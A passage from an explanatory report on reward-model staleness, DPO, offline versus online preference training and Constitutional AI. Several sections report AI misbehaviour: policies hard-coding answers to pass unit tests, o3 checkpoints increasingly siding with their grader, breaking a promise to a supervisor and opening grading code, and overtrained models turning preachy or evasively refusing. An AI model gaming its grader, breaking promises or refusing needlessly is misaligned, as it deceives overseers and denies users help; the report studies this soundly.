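The usual defence against a fixed reward model's errors is to penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without this penalty, then tested it at several strengths. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early.

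The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold reward. A developer who could see only the proxy reward would conclude that the penalty had made training more efficient. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. They also note that PPO's own limit on each update seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, though they do not know why.

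If the penalty works like early stopping, choosing its strength means choosing where on the curve to stop. The developer can't use the proxy reward to make that choice, because it keeps rising after answer quality peaks. They need some trusted judgments of answers the model gives later in training, even if the reward model never learns from them. The penalty still has a practical advantage over a fixed stopping time, since a run with a strong enough penalty levels off by itself.

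Another defence is an ensemble, several reward models trained for the same task with different samples of the labels or different random starting points. Christiano and colleagues used three and averaged their scores. A more cautious method gives each answer the lowest score any member assigns, which penalises answers the members disagree on.

The length example from the previous section shows when this works. Suppose three flexible judges are fitted to answers of 100 to 300 words (lengths 1 to 3). Because of noise in the labels, their scores differ slightly at length 2, where they are 1.55, 1.6 and 1.65, but widely at length 8, where they are 3.35, 1.6 and −0.15. A policy trained on the first judge's score moves to length 8, where the true value is 1.6. A policy trained on the lowest of the three scores moves to length 4, where the true value is 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.5.

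If the judges were instead three that could measure only length, then with plentiful labels all three would wrongly score 1,200 words above 1,000, whichever sample of the comparisons they learned from, and the lowest score would rise along with the others. An ensemble can reveal errors that come from having too few labels, but not errors that all its members share, and members fitted to the same old answers are likely to share many. This is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' summary of earlier work, which says that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. One paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), reports in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

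Christiano and colleagues also used disagreement within the ensemble to choose which clips to send for judgment, though this made results worse on some tasks. A project that has stopped collecting judgments cannot use an ensemble this way.

### Reward models built from another model

Many developers download a reward model instead of training their own, and choose it by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them questions that people had asked language models. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The answers came from 20 models or from people. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with how well reward models did at best-of-n sampling.

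Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning results could become significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. They advise against choosing a reward model by its benchmark score alone.

This finding concerns which model the developers built the reward model from, not the age of its labels, so it is not direct evidence about stale feedback. It still matters to anyone who plans to keep a reward model for a long time, because a team that moves its policy to a new base model but keeps the old reward model may create this mismatch, and the reward model's benchmark score will not change.

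### Replacing the reward model with a program

Some developers avoid learned reward models where they can. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with rules that checked whether final answers were correct and properly formatted. According to its January 2025 report, it avoided a neural reward model because one may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining one takes extra computing resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek thus saw problems with both freezing a reward model and updating it. Later in R1's training, it used reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, which simple rules cannot check.

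A program that compares a final number with a known solution is not trained on any policy's answers, so the argument that a reward model is only the best fit to the starting model's answers does not apply to it. Its verdict on a particular answer is the same, and equally correct, at the start and end of training.

But a program that never changes also keeps its loopholes. Unit tests, for example, run code on a few chosen inputs and accept anything that gives the expected outputs, including code that only recognises those inputs and returns hard-coded answers. Ibarz and colleagues point out that hand-written reward functions are open to reward hacking, as learned ones are. The policy may use a loophole more often as training continues, even though the loophole itself doesn't grow.

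How often the trained model cheats depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a program gives 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and the starting model writes a cheating solution once in 10,000 attempts. If it also solves the problem honestly 30% of the time, about one in 3,000 passing solutions is a cheat. Training towards a higher score multiplies the probability of every passing solution by the same factor, so this proportion stays the same at the optimum. But if the model solves the problem honestly only once in 100,000 attempts, 91% of passing solutions are cheats, and the model mostly learns to cheat. A learned reward model can be worse, because it may score a bad answer above every good one.

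In real training, a network uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so cheating that it learns on very hard problems could spread to problems it can solve honestly. Developers can limit this by removing problems that the model almost never solves, or by fixing the flaw in grading that rewards cheating. If a program does the grading, they can read the code, correct it, and apply the correction to every answer at once, with no new human judgments.

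### Policies that learn what their grader rewards

Gao and colleagues cautioned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not. More capable models have since come closer to doing this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training, to find out whether the model was coming to follow its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) instead of its users or developers. This is hard to observe directly because a grader usually rewards what the developers want.

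The team separated the two by giving copies of the model opposite information about what the grader preferred. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the grader preferred one behaviour and another party preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then behaves the way its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's supposed preference rather than the other party's. The team repeated this for four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of the run.

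The first evaluations covered harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little over the run. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

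The same method gave a larger effect on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the change, including that a later model might absorb the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for it.

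The study did not compare fixed graders with updated ones, so it cannot show that freezing a grader causes this behaviour. But it suggests that a grader's faults may matter more with capable policies. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training favoured answers that the policy happened to produce and the grader overrated. A model that reasons about its grader can look for such answers. On some evaluations, o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading code in up to a third of samples.

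Exploiting a loophole during training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests, and measured the difference in coding style between the two copies of each model. Training to cheat increased the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

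Correcting the grader may not stop a model from following whatever it believes the grader rewards, because the model can learn the new standard and follow that instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, calls this disposition reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model may cheat out of narrow habit, for example by marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward. Comparing the grader's scores with trusted judgments would then reveal nothing wrong, because the scores would be accurate and the answers good.

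## Training on a stored set of preference pairs

A fixed reward model can still score what the policy writes during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this step and trains the policy only on stored pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

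### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy: the starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled to sum to one. Solving for the score gives

score = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + constant

The constant comes from the rescaling and is the same for every answer to a prompt. Calculating it would mean summing over all possible answers, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. For each stored pair, let

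gap = log(policy / starting model) for the preferred answer − log(policy / starting model) for the rejected answer

The policy then implies a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)) for the recorded label, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−β × gap))

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores.

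A gradient step pushes the log probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with equal weight. That weight is β times the probability, under the policy's implied scores, that the rejected answer is the better one, so pairs the policy already ranks correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

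Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of 20%, the rejected answer 30%, and all other answers together 50%. The gap is 0 and the wrong label has a probability of 50%. Suppose also that training can adjust each probability separately, and that the first step multiplies the preferred answer's probability by e^0.5 and the rejected answer's by e^(−0.5), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 100%. The three probabilities become 33%, 18% and 49%, and the gap becomes 1. With β at 0.1, the wrong label still has a probability of 48%, so the next step is almost as strong as the first. Steps fall to a fifth of their original strength only when the gap reaches 22, when the ratio of preferred to rejected has grown about 3.5 billion times.

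A related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has a fixed target:

IPO loss = (β × gap − 1/2)²

With β at 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 5, where the ratio has grown about 150-fold. If the gap grows larger, training pushes it back toward 5.

Both losses depend only on the gap and do not score the answers that the policy now gives, so probability can move to unseen answers without changing the loss, as in Song and colleagues' example. The loss is even less informative when labels conflict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example in which the only data are two opposite labels for one pair. A policy that gives each of the two answers half the time minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always writes a third answer.

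Rafailov and colleagues assume that the starting model wrote the stored answers. When another model wrote them, they advise first training the starting model to imitate the preferred answers. This matches the model to the data at the beginning of preference training, but its answers can still become less like the stored ones as training continues.

### The same preference data, offline and online

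Comparing DPO with PPO cannot isolate the effect of stored answers, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the IPO loss throughout and changed only where the answers came from. It used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform on which people compare chatbots.

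The team trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for people, adapting the method of Gao and colleagues, and relabelled every pair with it. A preference model reads two answers together and estimates the probability that one is better. In the offline runs, the team trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they first fitted a smaller proxy preference model to the same pairs. The policy then generated two new answers to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy was trained on the result.

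Both designs relied on old feedback. The golden model judged no new answers during training, and the proxy never changed. Online training used no extra information about preferences and only applied the existing information to the policy's current answers.

The team measured quality by how often the golden model preferred the policy's answers to those of a fixed strong policy. They compared runs of different lengths and settings at equal KL divergence from the starting model. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, in both designs. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on every dataset. The difference in peaks was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Online training did better even though the team tried only one configuration for it, compared with several learning rates, penalty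 strengths and run lengths for offline training.

Tang and colleagues also found that the proxy became less accurate on the online policy's answers as the policy drifted, which Ackermann and colleagues' theory predicts. But training with the proxy still produced better policies than training directly on the accurate stored labels.

### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it uses more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. The new run reproduced the online one almost exactly when the pairs stayed in their original order. When the pairs were shuffled, it did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. The ordered and shuffled sets contain the same answers and labels, so variety alone cannot explain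 online training's advantage. The policy benefits from training on answers at about the time it would write them. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the timing need not be exact.

Offline training performed poorly even when the stored answers were good. In one experiment, a fully trained online policy wrote both answers in each pair, and the golden model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly and left it far behind the policy that had written the data. In theory, offline training should improve on whatever policy wrote the data, but this assumes that every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the dataset. In practice, a trained policy writes only a small range of answers.

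Another possibility is that an offline policy is a worse classifier than a preference model. DPO and IPO turn the policy into a classifier, because its implied scores rank any two answers. The proxy preference model classified 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that classified the pairs better did not write noticeably better answers. Online policies wrote the best answers, although their accuracy on the stored pairs stayed slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. As an online policy improves, the answers it trains on change, so it never trains for long on any fixed set.

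Offline training could also do worse because its loss contrasts preferred and rejected answers. To test this, the team replaced the IPO loss with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on every dataset they tested except Chatbot Arena. With imitation, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. This suggests that timing matters most for the part of the loss that makes rejected answers less likely. Once the policy has stopped writing an answer, making it even less likely does little to improve the answers it does write.

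Finally, Tang and colleagues tested whether larger policies would remove the need for online data. The gap narrowed only slowly as they increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to close it. They acknowledge that they did not test state-of-the-art models, so this conclusion is an extrapolation from much smaller ones.

None of the five explanations accounted for the whole gap, so the team varied which models generated the stored answers. Offline training worked best when the starting model, or a model close to it, had generated at least one answer in each pair. Pairing an early online policy's answer with a much better one from a later policy did not help. The most useful stored pairs therefore resemble those an online run would produce at its start.

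### Why the preferred answers become less likely

In these experiments, every kind of training made the stored preferred answers less likely, and offline training did so the most. The policy could still satisfy the loss by making the rejected answers less likely still. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trace this to the gradients of the DPO loss. Per unit of probability, the push on the rejected answer is larger than the push on the preferred one by a factor of

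probability of the preferred answer / probability of the rejected answer

The factor is 1.8 when the preferred answer has a probability of 33% and the rejected answer 18%, but it is 330 when the rejected answer's probability is 0.1%. The rejected answer's probability therefore falls quickly to near zero, and after that the pair has little influence on the preferred answer. The two answers often share many words, so the preferred answer tends to become less likely too, and the lost probability goes to answers nobody has judged.

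The uneven gradients alone cannot explain why the preferred answer becomes less likely. The gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are equal in size, and the preferred answer became more likely in the earlier example, where each probability could move separately. In practice it becomes less likely because a single network produces both answers, so lowering the probability of one affects the other. Yan and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a small network that chose among ten answers to four prompts. The preferred answers first became more likely and then less likely, while unseen answers became more likely. The effect was mildest when the network was likely to produce both stored answers at the start of training.

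A model can improve even while the probability it assigns to preferred answers falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that developers usually train the starting model to imitate the preferred answers before using DPO. The starting model therefore already matches the distribution of those answers closely, and almost any change to it lowers their average log probability. In the paper's experiments, the policies' summaries improved while this probability was falling and got worse only after it had fallen further.

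Yan and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy answers, using two Baichuan2 language models and mathematics problems. The on-policy answers were the ones GPT-4 judged best and worst among eight attempts by the model itself. The off-policy preferred answers were the dataset's reference solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

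| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| The model's own | The model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Reference solutions | The model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| The model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Reference solutions | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model became worse when another model had written the rejected answers. The larger model did almost as well with entirely off-policy pairs as with its own. Pairing a reference solution with the model's own wrong answer, which Yan and colleagues describe as common in industry, made little difference to either model. The off-policy answers differed from the model's own in quality as well as origin, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

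### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Policies trained directly on preference pairs still get worse if training continues for too long, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The experiments used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven values of β for each. As KL divergence grew, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones more often at first, and then less often.

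When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, the policies performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Developers commonly train on every stored pair once, so they may train well past this point. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO generally kept policies closer to the starting model than DPO did at the same β, which is consistent with its fixed target. Adding a correction for answer length did not prevent the decline.

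The usual training statistics did not show when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly had little relationship with summary quality. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and the summaries. Tang and colleagues' finding about classification supports the same conclusion. Rising accuracy on stored pairs shows that the policy is fitting the old labels, but a developer still has to judge new samples to find out whether its answers have improved.

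### Pairs from a stronger model

A weak policy may write nothing worth imitating, in which case a better model's answers could be more useful despite some mismatch with the policy. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources. For each prompt, the team took five answers from either the model they were about to train or the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The team then trained the model on these pairs with DPO for one pass.

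The stronger model's pairs worked clearly better for a version of Mistral 7B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but little other post-training. Two models that their developers had already tuned thoroughly did slightly better with their own pairs. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers with those of another GPT-4 model.

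| Model | Before training | Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B | Pairs from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 47.9% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

The models' own pairs were also stored, with answers and scores from before training, so the experiment compares two kinds of old data rather than old data with new. Both kinds helped a great deal. Qwen's pairs gave Llama 95% of the gain it got from its own pairs, and gave Gemma 87%. But the choice of outside model can matter much more. With pairs from Athene-70B instead of Qwen, Gemma reached only 57.2%, less than half the gain from its own pairs. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, Qwen's pairs and the model's own worked about equally well.

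Wang and colleagues suggest that Mistral suffered less from mismatched answers because it had received so little post-training, which left answer quality as the main influence. Their own method combines the two sources by having the stronger model write the first two, four or eight tokens of each answer and the model in training complete it. This raised the scores to 50.6% for Llama and 71.9% for Gemma. A good opening improves the rest of an answer, and the model in training would still be likely to write nearly all of the words itself.

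### Agents that search the web

Stored pairs are most attractive when producing new answers is slow or expensive. A research agent, for example, may make dozens of web searches before it answers a question. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OffSeeker* that 50 steps of online reinforcement learning for such an agent cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained an agent with 8 billion parameters entirely offline. It first imitated 33,000 records of successful searches by other models. Then it attempted tasks several times, a language model scored the attempts, and the team paired the two best with the two worst. DPO on about 21,000 of these pairs improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points.

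The finished OffSeeker agent scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult search questions in Chinese. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained with online reinforcement learning scored 25.5%, but WebExplorer, an online-trained agent the same size as OffSeeker, scored 31.8%. Across six benchmarks, OffSeeker led WebExplorer on three and trailed it on the other three. The agents also differed in their training data, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training offline.

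Before-and-after scores for individual agents are more informative, and the changes vary widely. Online reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of WebSailor-v2, an agent with 30 billion parameters, from 28.3% to 44.1%, but lowered that of DeepDive, which has 9 billion, from 15.7% to 15.1%. Zhou and colleagues have shown that offline training can produce a strong small agent, but not that their agent would have gained nothing from online training.

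Their estimate of zero search fees covers only training on the data, not the searches that produced it. They put the price at $1 per 1,000 searches and report about 11 tool calls per question. If every call had been a paid search, the searches for 33,000 records would have cost about $370, not counting attempts the team discarded. The saving comes mainly from reuse, because other developers can train on the same records without searching again.

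### How often the policy needs new answers

Developers can also choose an approach between using one stored set and generating new answers at every step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by having a copy of the policy write the answers and updating that copy at a different interval in each run. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two tasks, mathematics problems and ordinary requests from chatbot users. A program checked the final mathematics answers against known solutions, and a fixed reward model scored the answers to chatbot requests.

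| Updates to the copy that writes answers | Accuracy on Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | Not reported | 78.7% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

On both tasks, training on stored answers from the starting model produced about half the improvement of online training. Occasionally updating the copy of the model that generated the answers recovered nearly all the rest. The judge was the same at every setting, so the shortfall came from the age of the answers, not the age of the judge. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm.

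The tolerable delay depended on the task. In mathematics, answers could be up to 100 steps old without a measurable loss. With the reward model, training at that interval was too unstable, although that task's settings also differed, with a full pass through its 1,000 prompts taking only 32 steps. The high win rates also call for some caution because answers grew longer during these runs as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by using a length-adjusted score to choose among the saved versions of each policy, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length.

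Fewer updates make training easier to run, because many machines can generate answers in parallel between updates. Since delays of several steps do little harm, a developer who can generate and score new answers has little reason to train on one stored set throughout.

### Labels that age because tastes change

Preference pairs can also become outdated while the policy stands still. People may learn new facts, social norms may change, or the group of people using a model may become different. In a dataset that took years to collect, old and new labels then contradict each other, and DPO treats the contradiction as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO that gives old pairs exponentially less weight. If T is the present and t is when someone labelled the pair, its loss is multiplied by

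γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With monthly steps and γ at 0.95, the newest labels have a weight of 1, labels a year older have 0.54, and labels four years older have 0.09. Suppose 1,000 of the four-year-old labels favour formal answers and 200 of the newest favour informal ones. Without weights, 83% of the evidence favours formality. With them, 70% favours informality.

The discount also discards information. If equal numbers of labels arrive each month and γ is 0.95, the total weight of all labels never exceeds that of 20 months of undiscounted labels. The discount reduces the weight of a label about correct arithmetic as quickly as one about fashionable style. A developer could avoid some of this loss by using different discounts for different subjects, if the data record what each prompt is about.

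In experiments, the method did much better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed, and equally well when they did not. Son and colleagues simulated the changes, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the labels, suddenly or gradually. Two reward models may not differ in the same ways as people surveyed years apart, so the results show that the method can follow a change, but they don't measure how much real preferences change.

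The method does not correct for drift in the policy. It gives an old label full weight even if the answers came from a model that is no longer used. Importance-weighted versions of DPO address this problem.

### When stored pairs are enough

Stored pairs work best when the policy does not need to change much, because new samples add little if the best answers resemble those already in the dataset. Tang and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues (2024), who found no clear advantage for online training when the highest-reward answers were similar to the stored ones. This is more likely to be the case when adjusting a model's tone or format than when teaching it to solve problems it has rarely solved.

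The starting model should also have written at least one answer in each pair, unless it is so weak that a better model's answers are worth the mismatch. Pairs that suited one starting model may be off-policy for its successor, so a developer who changes the base model has to check the pairs again. The labels must still reflect what the developer wants, and someone has to judge the model's samples during training, because the best checkpoint may come before the end of the first pass through the data.

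In many of the remaining cases, the choice depends on how much new pairs cost. If each new answer requires dozens of paid searches, or only scarce experts can judge it, a developer may reasonably accept a smaller improvement from stored pairs. Writing new pairs every few steps is usually better if a program or an existing reward model can score new answers cheaply.

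## Generating training data and rubrics from written principles

A developer can easily replace training data that a language model has generated from written principles, but the data still go stale, so the developer has to know which models and principles each item depends on. *Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's 2022 method in enough detail to trace these dependencies through every stage.

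### Critiques and revisions

Anthropic started from a model it had trained only to be helpful. It used 182,831 red-teaming prompts, which are meant to get harmful answers out of a model. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model wrote the other 140,335 in the same style.

The helpful model answered each prompt, then followed one instruction to criticise its answer and another to rewrite it. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. It then criticised this answer, saying that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy, and rewrote it to advise against the hacking. The model repeated the critique and revision until it had done both four times, each time starting from its latest answer and following one of 16 principles drawn at random.

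This produced about 731,000 revisions. Anthropic trained a pretrained model to imitate all of them. The training data also included about 271,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, to keep the new model helpful.

The quality of the revisions depends on the model that writes them. Critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first.

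No later stage of the same run trains on these revisions, so changes to the policy during reinforcement learning do not make them outdated. They become outdated when a developer reuses them to train the next model. If that model already writes better than the one that produced the revisions, imitating them could make its answers worse. The developer can avoid this by keeping the prompts and principles and having the stronger model write new revisions.

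### AI labels and the reward model

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one, chose the better answer according to a principle from a second list of 16. Anthropic stored the probability of each choice instead of only the winner, which gave much better results. In one variant, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. Anthropic therefore limited the stored probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

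These labels covered only harmlessness. Anthropic combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and fitted a reward model, which it calls a preference model, to both sets. Anthropic then trained the policy against this fixed reward model on about 1.28 million prompts. Three quarters of these prompts were new at this stage and had no stored comparison.

Anthropic used the fine-tuned model to write the answers being compared and also started reinforcement learning from it. It expected this to help because the policy's answers would resemble those in the reward model's training data, "at least during early phases of RL". Later in training, the reward model can lose accuracy just as one trained on human labels can.

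AI labels also depend on the model that produced them. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model prefers it, so any bias in that model can affect the policy. Anthropic tested possible feedback models on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy rose with model size, and written reasoning helped the larger models. A newer feedback model might therefore correct some of the old labels, even if the answers and the principles stay the same.

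### Signs of overtraining

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than models trained on human labels. But when Anthropic trained it for too long, it became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions. It also added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to red-team prompts. A likely explanation is that the reward model had learned to associate supportive language with good answers.

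Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers. This seemed to help, but Anthropic judged it by reading answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. Anthropic also reports that using 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one.

Some of the advantage of AI feedback over human feedback may have come from labels that matched the standard used in the evaluation, rather than from the use of AI. When Anthropic collected its human harmlessness labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which probably favoured evasive refusals such as "I can't answer that". For the new evaluation, it asked workers to prefer an answer that explained the model's objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The models trained on human labels were therefore judged by a different standard from the one they had learned, and their harmlessness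 scores fell late in training.

*Constitutional AI* proposes updating the reward model with new AI labels during training, so that it stays accurate on what the policy currently writes. Anthropic had found such updates valuable with human feedback, and AI labels would allow them to be fully automated. The paper left this to future work and kept the reward model fixed in its experiments. It also warns that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. Automatic updates would add to this risk unless people kept reading some of the answers.

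### Asking the judge during training

A developer can also skip the reward model and have a language model score each new answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared this design with the usual one, using Google's PaLM 2 models.

They first tested whether AI labels could replace human labels for training a reward model. The policy was a small model, PaLM 2 XS, and the much larger PaLM 2 L supplied the AI labels. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time with AI labels and 73% with human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a separate test, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the starting model. AI labels did this well even though the reward models trained on them agreed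 with people less often on held-out pairs (74.2% for summaries, compared with 79.3% for human labels).

In the direct version, the judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10. The team used the probability of every rating, not only the most likely one:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns a 50% probability to each of the ratings 7 and 8, the score is 7.5. The team then rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1. The table compares the two designs on summarisation, with PaLM 2 XS as the judge in both.

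| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels and a reward model, against the starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring, against the starting model | 74% | 65% |
| Direct scoring, against AI labels and a reward model | 60% | 56% |

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct scoring did better. It does not lose information by copying the judge's preferences into another model, and it has no reward model to become stale. The experiment cannot separate these effects. Direct scoring also used ratings of single answers, while the reward model learned from labels for pairs, and PaLM 2 XS was poor at judging pairs. When the team swapped the order of two summaries, the model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases. The team averaged the two orders to reduce this bias, but some of the advantage may still come from rating answers one at a time.

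Direct scoring needs more judgments than labelling pairs for a reward model. The summarisation dataset contains about 92,000 pairs, which a judge has to label only once. Training the policy took eight passes through about 117,000 posts, so a direct judge had to rate roughly 935,000 summaries. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices and that a human label cost $0.67. A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between a large judge that labels pairs in advance and a small one that scores answers throughout training. In these experiments, the small judge scoring directly did about as well against the starting model (74%) as the large judge working through a reward model (71%), though the two figures come from separate comparisons.

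A direct judge, like a program that checks answers, has not been fitted to the starting model's answers, but a policy can still learn to exploit the judge's fixed biases. The judge can be useful even if it writes no better than the policy. In the helpfulness experiment, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, and people preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 66% of the time.

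### Revising one principle

Suppose a developer has used Anthropic's 2022 method, and both lists of principles include an instruction to prefer answers that give no medicine doses. The developer now decides that this is too cautious and replaces it with an instruction to prefer answers that give the dose printed on the packet and explain when to ask a doctor. When a user asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache, the developer now prefers an answer to the refusal that the old instruction favoured.

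Each AI label used one of 16 principles, drawn at random, so about 11,400 of the 182,831 labels used the old principle. The old principle influenced a larger share of the revisions, because each revision started from the one before. By the fourth revision, it had influenced 23% of the answers. Across all four rounds, it influenced about 107,000 of the 731,000 revisions, or 15%.

A developer who recorded which principle applied at each step can find these items. Most of them have nothing to do with medicine, so searching for questions about doses would narrow the list. That search should also cover items produced under other principles, because a principle against dangerous advice might have led to the same refusals.

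| Stored item | What to do after the revision |
|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | Keep them, and add questions about doses if there are few |
| Revisions | Regenerate those about doses |
| Fine-tuned model | Retrain it on the corrected revisions |
| Pairs of answers | Have the retrained model write new pairs about doses |
| AI labels | Label the new pairs, and relabel any old pairs about doses that remain |
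| Human helpfulness labels | Keep them, but check those about doses |
| Reward model | Refit it to the corrected labels |
| Policy | Train it again against the new reward model |

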